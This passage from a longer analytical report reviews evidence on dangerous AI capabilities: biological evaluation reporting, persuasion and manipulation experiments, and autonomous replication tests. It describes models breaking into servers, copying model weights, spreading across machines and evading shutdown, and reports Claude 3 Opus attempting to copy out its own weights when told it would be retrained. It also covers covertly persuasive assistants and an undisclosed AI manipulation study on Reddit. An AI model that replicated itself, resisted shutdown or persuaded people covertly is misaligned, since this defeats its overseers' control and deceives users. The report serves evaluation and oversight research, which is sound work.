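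Even honest reports can be hard to use. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026 by the research organisation GovAI, found that biological evaluations are difficult to compare across companies because their methods, human baselines and formats differ. GovAI wants companies to report uplift in a standard form and to say in advance what they will do when a model reaches each threshold. Its June report, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, found the same lack of agreement about safeguards. It recommends publishing how easily people can get round the filters and how often the filters block harmless questions.

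Much of this could improve quickly. Reed and colleagues found that 16 of the 23 STREAM criteria were each met, at least partly, by at least one of the three reports from 2025, so companies could make progress just by copying one another. No report met the other seven. For example, none specified what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion, which is close to Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2. Fixing that would take little work and reveal nothing about pathogens. A repeat of the assessment by a second group would be useful, since two of the assessors, McCaslin and Righetti, helped write the STREAM standard.

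McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can satisfy STREAM even if its evaluations are highly flawed, and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. The standard is meant to let readers see the flaws, but it can't reveal whether a company has left out an inconvenient test. It also doesn't make a harmless proxy task any more like the harmful task it stands in for.

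The first version also covers only benchmarks, whereas the hardest decisions now depend on exercises with human experts. According to GovAI, companies have mostly evaluated the versions of their models that they sell to everyone and given less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes, in which approved scientists may get a model with fewer restrictions. After its five cases, Anthropic concluded that such programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities.

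## Persuasion: large effects in experiments, uncertain effects in ordinary life

Researchers can test persuasion on people much more easily than they can test help with weapons. A volunteer can agree to discuss housing policy with a chatbot, answer some questions, and learn afterwards what the chatbot was meant to do. The researchers can then publish nearly everything, including the instructions they gave the chatbot.

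The feared harm is an effect on a whole society, such as a changed election result. Researchers can't experiment on a copy of an electorate, so they test individuals and infer what would happen to millions of people, most of whom never agreed to a conversation about politics.

Debriefing volunteers, which means telling them the truth after an experiment, is a safeguard only if it undoes the persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Models allowed to lie could strengthen belief in the theory as well as weaken it, but later corrections reversed the increase. This suggests that debriefing can protect volunteers in experiments, but the target of a real campaign might never receive a correction.

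### How researchers measure persuasion

In a randomised comparison, researchers assign people by chance either to a conversation in which a model tries to persuade them or to something else, such as a chat about an unrelated subject. This makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody measured. Any difference between them afterwards is therefore due to the persuasion or to luck, and luck matters less as the groups get larger.

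Some studies report the difference in points on a scale from 0 to 100. Others use standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread, and in a bell-shaped distribution about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. The calculation is:

effect = (average answer of the persuaded group − average answer of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

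Measuring shifts in standard deviations lets us compare questions that use different scales. If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the population to past about 64% of it. A shift of 0.034 moves the same person past about 51%.

### Strong persuaders in paid conversations

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations averaged about nine minutes. Participants could have collected their fee after two exchanges but typically stayed for seven.

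One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, which doesn't mean that 12% of people changed sides. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by AI, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

The models persuaded people mostly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than half a point. The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims. Under the facts-and-evidence instruction, 62% of that GPT-4o version's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product, because telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

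Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to choose the most persuasive of several replies. With its help, a small model that anyone can download was as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Controls on the largest models would therefore not prevent a small group from using a highly persuasive model.

A later series of experiments, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with experts, including world championship debaters and professional canvassers. Some of the experts chose their own issues, did research in advance and competed for £1,000 bonuses, but the AI systems were still reliably more persuasive. After coaching, the experts matched the AI only when it was restricted to human typing speed and message length. In a final study, AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm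 at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

These experiments fully demonstrate that the models can persuade someone who has agreed to talk. The models did this directly, in conversation, and did it better than people who persuade for a living. Using that ability to change a society would also require getting people into the conversation, which the experiments did by paying participants.

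### Changing opinions and getting people to act

An opinion given in a survey also doesn't show whether someone will act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments, with 14,779 participants in total, to test whether conversations with AI could get people to sign real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. Someone counted as having signed only after going to a separate website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation.

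Persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with conversations about neutral subjects. In the second experiment, that meant about 20 more signers per hundred people. The effect on donations was far smaller, at about eight pence per person in the first experiment.

The petition experiments found no detectable correlation between how much an approach changed people's opinions and how many signatures it produced. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation style in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second.

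With only 15 combinations, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, and the estimate from eight strategies is even less certain. The strategies also produced similar numbers of signatures, which left little variation to explain. So the experiments don't establish that opinions and actions are unrelated.

The detailed results are better evidence of a mismatch between changing opinions and getting signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but of the eight strategies it produced the smallest increase in signatures. The conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the petition, but mainly got signatures from people who already supported it. A model can evidently mobilise sympathisers without converting anyone, and a study that measures only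 opinions would miss most of this effect.

### Testing for manipulation without doing harm

Persuading someone to sign a petition isn't harmful in itself. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework a few months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. Google DeepMind has since tried to measure harmful manipulation separately from other persuasion.

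*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Rational persuasion offers reasons the person can examine and reject. The paper's nine studies tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on the topics of public policy, investment and health supplements.

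Some participants talked with a model that had a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked with a model that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards. In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal.

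Manipulating more often usually didn't work better. In the policy studies, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, but the two versions didn't differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success, though this comparison was exploratory and didn't establish cause. Counting manipulative sentences is therefore a poor way to measure influence, even though those sentences may be objectionable whether or not they work.

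The results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the cards were unusually persuasive. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States. A company would therefore need many studies to rule out harmful manipulation worldwide.

None of these studies could cause the harm in question, because the supplements, investment funds and non-profit groups were invented and participants learned this at the end. The outcome measure also counts anyone who changed their mind for a good reason. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU's ban on manipulative AI applies only where a system causes or is likely to cause significant harm, which an ethical experiment may not do to its volunteers.

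In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a summary for Google DeepMind, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the controlled studies does "not necessarily predict real-world behaviors". The company is looking for ethical ways to test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs, where people might be easier to influence and a mistake could do more damage.

More recent research has looked at longer contact with models. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked models for advice every day for five days. People whose model was personalised differed from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information. The study was about personalisation rather than manipulation, but it is closer to ordinary use than a single conversation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside cyber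 and biological misuse and includes independent testing.

### Realism without consent

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion in a setting closer to ordinary life, without telling participants about the experiment. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. AI-controlled accounts posted 1,783 comments there over four months, according to The Decoder. The identities they claimed included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

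The forum's members had not agreed to take part, and its rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers also falsely told their model that the users had consented, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that a person had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen.

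The university's ethics committee had warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Afterwards the lead researcher received a formal warning. The university at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the findings important, but after the backlash the researchers decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts and began making legal demands.

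The best-known result is an 18% success rate for comments personalised to the user. Even if that figure is right, it may not apply to ordinary life, because it comes from a forum whose members ask to have their views challenged and can reward an argument without changing how they vote. A draft of the study circulated, but it has not been peer reviewed. The researchers gained some realism but did not produce evidence that others could examine and build on.

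The researchers could have used a less realistic method. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything on the forum. The moderators pointed out this contrast and said they were happy to help researchers who asked first.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) reports an experiment that was both realistic and consensual. Registered voters in three American states used a specially built assistant, much like ChatGPT, for four weeks. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

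For eight weeks, 1,422 people used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was to raise the topic only when a conversation gave a natural opening, such as a question about jobs or taxes, and to spend only a sentence or two on it. Another 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, and ended with one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

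All participants had agreed to join a study in which they might encounter persuasive information, but they didn't know what the subject would be.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | about 0 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

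The covert effect was only just statistically significant. For the hypothetical vote, it could not be distinguished from zero.

A developer might conclude from the right-hand column alone that AI could overturn a referendum, or stop worrying after seeing only the left-hand column. Weak models don't explain the difference, because in a separate test with paid volunteers, the two models behind the assistant moved opinions on the same policy by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in one conversation.

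### Where the tenfold difference comes from

The assistant brought up basic income in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never received the covert message. That share would have been higher if the researchers had not intervened. After five weeks only a third had encountered the subject, so the researchers gave every group an economics news story and suggested topics that would create more openings for it.

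The effect on people who heard the argument must be larger than the average for the whole group. Being assigned to the covert assistant raised the share of people who heard its side of the argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the group average of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people it reached, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

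Those people also heard much less about basic income. Sentences that named it came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. Repetition didn't obviously make up for this. The third of participants whose habits offered the most openings for persuasion had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but they were no more persuaded.

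Timing explains some of the remaining difference, and the headline comparison doesn't adjust for it. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while a covert remark might have been several weeks old. This matters because persuasion fades. In an earlier test on the same platform, paid conversations about social media moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues showed a steeper decline over a month. If the open conversation's effect had faded at similar rates, it would have been about 0.13 to 0.22 some weeks later, which is four to six times the covert effect rather than the unadjusted ten.

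This adjustment is rough because it borrows rates of decline from other subjects. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, which would have measured the decline directly, but they cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

### How far the result reaches

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument about politics. This is a reasonable conclusion about cases where a company quietly changes its chatbot's instructions, but the experiment supports it less well for other kinds of campaign.

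The experiment tested one policy, basic income, which the researchers chose because few Americans have firm views on it and because it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. They expect even smaller effects on a divisive issue or in a prominent election. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it, and opinions about a little-known local candidate might be as easy to change as opinions about basic income.

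The participants were also unusual. Of the nearly five million people invited, 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. The researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. This probably created more opportunities for persuasion than ordinary use would, which makes the small effect more striking. But someone filling a weekly quota may be less attentive than someone with a real question, and people who know they are in a study may be more guarded.

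The restrained instructions are a more important limit, because a company that argued more forcefully, or trained its model specifically for persuasion, might have a larger effect. Velez and colleagues reply that users would notice and leave. Their participants rated even the subtle assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it, but they used it about as much as the comparison group did. They may have stayed because they were paid, so the experiment can't show how many customers a company would lose.

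Small effects also add up across a large population. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million voters use an assistant that favours one side of a ballot proposal, and that half of them start on the other side. A shift of one percentage point among those five million is 50,000 votes, enough to decide a close contest but few others. The 95% interval for the hypothetical vote ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the same calculation gives a range from a loss of 80,000 votes to a gain of 185,000. An experiment with 3,160 people therefore can't rule out an effect that would matter in a tight race, though it can rule out the kind of landslide that the open conversation result seems to suggest.

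### People who ask, and people who get a text

The assistant had to wait for an opening, but some voters provide one by asking a chatbot how to vote. They have already chosen the subject and are waiting for an answer, so their situation is much closer to the open conversation than to the covert one. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a survey showing that about half of American adults use chatbots. McQue found that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates.

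In late September 2026, about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. These shares are small, but 0.01% of a billion conversations would be 100,000, and the figures come from more than a month before the midterm elections.

Campaigns can also start the conversation themselves. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that American campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. A campaign can be open about what it wants and can raise an issue such as taxes itself. But it needs the voter to reply, and most of the evidence on persuasive conversations comes from people who were paid to have them.

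So far, there is little sign of large effects outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had a superhuman persuader, the results should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also accepts that the ability is real but thinks that turning it into influence may be harder. The absence of visible results is a fair argument against a dramatic effect but a weaker one against a small effect, because an election has no comparison group that would separate a shift of one percentage point from everything else that affects the result.

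Outsiders can look for attempts at persuasion instead of its effects. A chatbot can persuade people covertly only through what it tells them, so independent auditors could ask it the same questions every week and check whether its answers had begun to favour one side. Velez and colleagues recommend such audits. They also want future tests to measure how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. The companies that run the chatbots have the best records for measuring this.

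## Autonomous replication: showing the steps inside a closed environment

Unlike persuasion, autonomous replication mostly involves computers, so testers can try it on their own machines, as they do with cyber ranges. But the danger comes from copies that keep running while people try to get rid of them, and testers who let that happen would have lost control of the experiment.

METR named this threat "rogue replication" in 2024. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

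### Four parts of the task

RepliBench, a set of tests that AISI published in 2025, divides autonomous replication into four parts. A model has to acquire resources, obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), run a copy on new computers, and keep the copy running.

Running a copy is the easiest part to test in isolation, because installing and starting a model is much the same work on a tester's server as on anyone else's. Testers can then check whether it worked by seeing if the copy answers messages.

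Whether a model could get hold of its own weights is harder to judge. An open-weight model doesn't need to steal them because they are already public, but a closed model would have to get past its developer's security. Testers can build an imitation of that security and see whether a model gets a dummy file out. The result applies to the real system only if the imitation is equally well defended, which is hard for outsiders to check because developers have good reasons not to publish how their defences work.

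A closed environment is a weak test of whether a model can obtain money and computing power. Testers can give the model a simulated bank account and cloud company and score whether it rents a server. But a real cloud company checks identities and closes suspicious accounts, and a real customer decides whether the work is worth paying for. The closed test has neither, so it mostly measures whether the model can fill in forms.

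Tests of persistence have the same limitation. They can show whether a copy restarts after a crash, but not whether it would survive an administrator who has noticed it and is trying to remove it.

Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks. This is a lenient standard, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time would meet it if the tries are independent. The benchmark also scored each task separately, and no model had to complete the whole replication process from beginning to end. In AISI's later measurements, replication capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to Air and colleagues.

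### The Fudan claims

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai did ask models to complete a whole task, though a shorter one. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported success with two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They warned that uncontrolled copying could lead AI systems to form a species of their own and collude against people.

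*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended earlier work by testing 32 systems, with ten attempts each. A system had to transfer its own files to a second machine, install whatever was missing, and start a separate copy that answered messages. Nobody gave it a procedure or helped it. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion.

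OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their own models could complete only a few related tasks. Their tests differed from the Fudan team's, so the results do not necessarily conflict. The Fudan team worked mainly with open-weight models because a copy of a closed system would stop working if its developer turned off the servers it depends on.

The obvious criticism is that copying files to a prepared machine is a small part of the threat. The Fudan definition covers only a device that the system already "has access to", and the target was a container on the researchers' own server with basic software installed. The systems didn't have to find a victim, pay for anything or hide. The result still meets the definition that the researchers chose, but "red line" is a misleading description of it, since most people who worry about that line are thinking of copies that nobody can remove.

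In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) compared the 2025 Fudan study with RepliBench. They judged that both measured the right thing reasonably well, but urged caution about how much of the capability each covered and how far the results would apply outside the laboratory. They counted the Fudan study as weak evidence that models can replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't, so they rated the overall case "speculative".

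This is less of a conflict than it appears from the rating, because a model can finish a short task on a prepared machine and still fail a longer list of harder ones. Uuk and colleagues also searched for studies only up to August 2025, so their assessment leaves out the 2026 experiments, which changed the evidence considerably.

### Breaking in, copying and moving on

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the AI safety group Palisade Research added the step that the Fudan tests had left out. Their model first had to break into a server, then install a working copy of a model there. It received one instruction and no further help.

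| Model doing the work | Model copied | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 16 of 48 (33%) |

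The figures exclude runs in which a model refused the task. That is the right way to measure capability, but it obscures how often models refused. GPT-5.4, for example, refused in 46 of 82 runs.

Only the Qwen models replicated themselves in the strict sense. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Alibaba's Qwen model instead. Opus 4.6's 81% is evidence that it can break into a simple server and set up a large model there, which is most of the work of replication. It doesn't show whether Opus could steal its own weights from Anthropic.

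The rise from 6% to 81% took nine months, from the release of Opus 4 in May 2025 to that of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Newer models are much better at breaking into networks, as the Zero Energy results show, so the best models of December 2026 would probably do at least as well as Opus 4.6 on the same servers.

Copies could also make further copies. In one experiment, Qwen3.6-27B spread through a chain of machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. At each stop the new copy broke into the next server through a different kind of weakness. The model completed three rounds in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help before the researchers ended the experiment. This one run shows that the chain is possible, but not how often it would work.

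The study's weakness is that its targets were easy. Air and colleagues built each server with a single, easy flaw and none of the usual defences, left login details where a successful intruder would find them, and told the model which server to attack. They acknowledge that real servers rarely expose login details like this. They also think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the research had value but expected the results to look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring.

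Anyone with suitable hardware can check the result, because the team published its test environment, its instructions to the models and records of the runs. Publishing these creates some information hazard, which seems tolerable while the targets are practice servers with flaws built in. Publication would be harder to defend if someone repeated the work against realistic servers.

### Multiplying the steps

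Benchmarks such as RepliBench leave readers to work out what a set of separate scores implies about the whole task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replication takes four steps and a model completes each of them 80% of the time. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one makes success at another neither more nor less likely, the calculation is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

So a model that does well on every part would fail at the whole more often than not.

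The steps are probably not independent, though, and assuming they are could make the estimate too high or too low. A model that handles one server well will probably handle the next one well too. In the extreme case, the same 80% of runs succeed at every step, and the overall rate is 80%. But a careless early step can also leave a problem that makes a later one fail. If a different fifth of the runs fails at each step, only 20% reach the end. Four scores of 80% are therefore compatible with any overall rate from 20% to 80%, and narrowing that range requires running the steps together.

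Retries change the figure even more. If the steps are independent and the model gets three tries at each, it passes each step 99.2% of the time and finishes about 97% of the time. If it has to start again from the beginning after any failure, three attempts give it about a 79% chance. These figures assume that nobody reacts to a failure. If half of all failures alert somebody who shuts the model down, it passes each step only 89% of the time and finishes about 62% of the time, even with unlimited retries. In a closed environment there is nobody to alert, so the tests can't measure how much a failure would reduce the model's chances.

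Air and colleagues ran the steps together, so their counts for Qwen3.5-122B need no assumption about independence:

| Stage | Runs that reached it | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the task | 47 | |
| Took control of the server | 30 | 64% |
| Started a second agent to do the copying | 15 | 50% |
| Found the model's files | 12 | 80% |
| Copied them | 9 | 75% |
| Got an answer from the copy | 9 | 100% |

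The shares can be multiplied, giving 19%, because each one counts only the runs that had passed the earlier steps. Half of the runs that took control of the server never started copying. Similarly, Opus 4.5 broke into the server in all 37 of its runs but produced only six working copies. A tester who had measured only the break-ins would have badly overestimated both models' ability to replicate.

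Failures like these aren't very reassuring, because they often have mundane causes. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to slow transfers or to the model running out of room for text, and better supporting software might fix both.

### Small models on cheap devices

A large model needs expensive processors, which limits where it can run. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of whether smaller models could spread through cheap household devices.

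Autonomous replication depends partly on hardware. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. It ran at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, or about 43 minutes per thousand tokens. Saxton ran a model with one billion parameters on a small computer at home. It produced text faster than he could read, but it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of permitted devices. For now, the models that fit comfortably on very cheap hardware aren't very good.

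The other part of the answer comes from a simulated network of eight devices, where a model had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reported that GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 28% to 99%. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them, which is roughly consistent with the arithmetic above.

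Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. That forecast is unusually easy to check, since anyone at Anthropic can rerun the test on new models the following January. The result would not settle whether such a model could spread in the real world.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux project, objected that Anthropic had engineered the experiment to succeed. Anthropic's own software launched the programs, the programs had instructions to spread, and the target devices required no login. He said the test still failed to demonstrate the headline claim. The researchers describe the results as an upper bound, and Saxton quotes them conceding that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

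Kurtzer is right that GLM-5.2's success proves little about devices with any protection. But the experiment works as a hoop test, because small models that can't spread through eight unprotected machines would presumably do worse against protected ones. Their failure is reassuring, but it won't be for long if the forecast is right.

### Surviving people who want it gone

Most experiments that include some opposition have used a very predictable opponent. Pan and colleagues told some systems to avoid being shut down and recorded cases in which the systems succeeded. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) introduces a scenario in which an automated process periodically removes running services to free up resources. This is closer to the real problem than an empty network, because the agent has a reason to make copies before it is removed. But the process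 follows a schedule, whereas a human administrator would wonder where the copies came from, warn other people and change tactics.

That matters because a replicator spreads if each copy makes more than one further copy, on average, before somebody removes it, and dies out if it makes fewer than one. In the third round of Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 6% of attempts. If that rate held everywhere, which it wouldn't, and defenders removed each copy after ten attempts, it would leave 0.6 successors on average and the population would shrink. If defenders reacted more slowly and each copy had time for 30 attempts, it would leave 1.8 and the population would grow, even though the model was no more capable.

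Air and colleagues worry that people would react too slowly, because each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. But that median comes from ordinary intrusions, and copying Qwen3.5-122B means moving about 119 gigabytes and then keeping an expensive processor busy. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought that transfers of this size would produce a lot of suspicious traffic on a monitored network. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine where people work with AI. Each view is probably right for some organisations, and no closed test can show which kind a replicator would encounter more often.

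Small models on household devices would need far less data and might attract less attention, since few people monitor a television box. They also could not be shut off from a central place. Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to grow slowly, doubling over days. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) reports Anthropic's advice to make devices harder to infect but also "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay".

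The evidence is also much better for the threat of a person deliberately releasing a self-copying program than for that of a model spreading on its own initiative. The person can supply the first machine, the weights, the money and the instruction to spread, which is roughly what the testers did. A model acting on its own initiative would have to provide all of these itself. A leading closed model would have to steal its weights and find somewhere to run them. One expert told Live Science that this wasn't currently feasible for a model as powerful as Mythos.

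A model would also have to be inclined to replicate. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers had trained it on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. In the comparison condition, the rate was 0.5%. Air and colleagues also note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its own tests.

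### Thresholds that include earning and surviving

Whether anyone has already demonstrated autonomous replication depends heavily on the definition:

| Definition | What it requires | Can a closed test meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | A separate running copy, with the same functions, on a device within reach | Yes |
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | A complete working copy on other machines, without supervision | Yes |
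| OpenAI's earlier framework | Self-replication with minimal human instruction | Largely |
| Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's earlier accounts | Making copies, surviving autonomously and maintaining a network of agents | Only the copying |
| METR's rogue replication | Acquiring resources and evading shutdown | No |

Pan and colleagues quote the company wording from documents of 2025 and earlier. Companies have since given replication a smaller role. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy at first treated it as a reason for stronger safeguards, then in 2024 as a "checkpoint" that didn't by itself require them, and in 2026 left it out of its thresholds. OpenAI now treats replication as a subject for research.

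A definition that only requires a working copy is easy to test, but a model can meet it without being dangerous. Broader definitions, which also require the model to earn money or survive attempts to shut it down, are closer to the harm, but no responsible test can meet them in full. To earn money, the model needs someone outside the experiment to pay it without knowing that they are dealing with a test. Survival is even harder to show, because as long as the testers keep a reliable off switch, the model survives only because they choose not to use it. To show that nobody could shut it down, they would have to give up the switch and fail to stop the model by every other means, and by then they would have released it.

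Uuk and colleagues similarly argue that responsible research may never produce highly realistic evidence for the worst dangerous capabilities, and that regulators shouldn't take this limit as a sign that a capability is absent. The warning is fair, but it isn't evidence that a model has the capability, since it would apply equally to a model that was very bad at replicating.

Testers could still run more realistic tests than they have. A cloud company could let a model try to open accounts while its fraud team worked as usual, with only a few managers aware of the test. Professional defenders could hunt for copies on a large practice network, using any method except shutting the whole network down. Testing whether a model can earn money is harder, because customers who know about the test aren't ordinary customers. All such tests would also need very good containment. Android Authority's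 *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) covers cyber tests that reached real companies. People could at least end those runs, but a replication test that leaked might leave copies running somewhere else.

According to *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a summary of METR's 2024 post, the organisation gave low priority to a separate threshold for rogue replication and concentrated on general autonomy and the ability to adapt. These are safer to measure, and a model that lacked them would be unlikely to last long on its own. But a model can be very good at working alone for days and still be unable to pay its bills or keep running when a determined administrator tries to shut it down. A high score, like success in the replication tests, therefore doesn't show that a model could survive in the real world.

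## Which risks companies and governments acted on first

If companies and governments acted first on the risks that are easiest to demonstrate, rules on cyberattacks should have come first and rules on biological weapons last. Whether the actual order matches this depends on what counts as acting.

Lawmakers can name a risk in a law or code, which may require developers to do little more than write about it. Officials can test models for the risk or get developers to run the tests. Governments can also impose binding limits, such as forbidding a developer to offer a model to certain customers. Companies have a similar range of options, since a company that sets a capability threshold has to do almost nothing until a model gets near it.

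### The dates

| Risk | Best public demonstration | First company threshold or safeguard | First government rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Repairs of flaws that Mythos Preview found (from April 2026); Zero Energy (December 2026) | Threshold: OpenAI, December 2023. Stronger safeguards: OpenAI, February 2026 | Binding: US reporting order, October 2023 to January 2025. Voluntary: US hacking tests, August 2026 |
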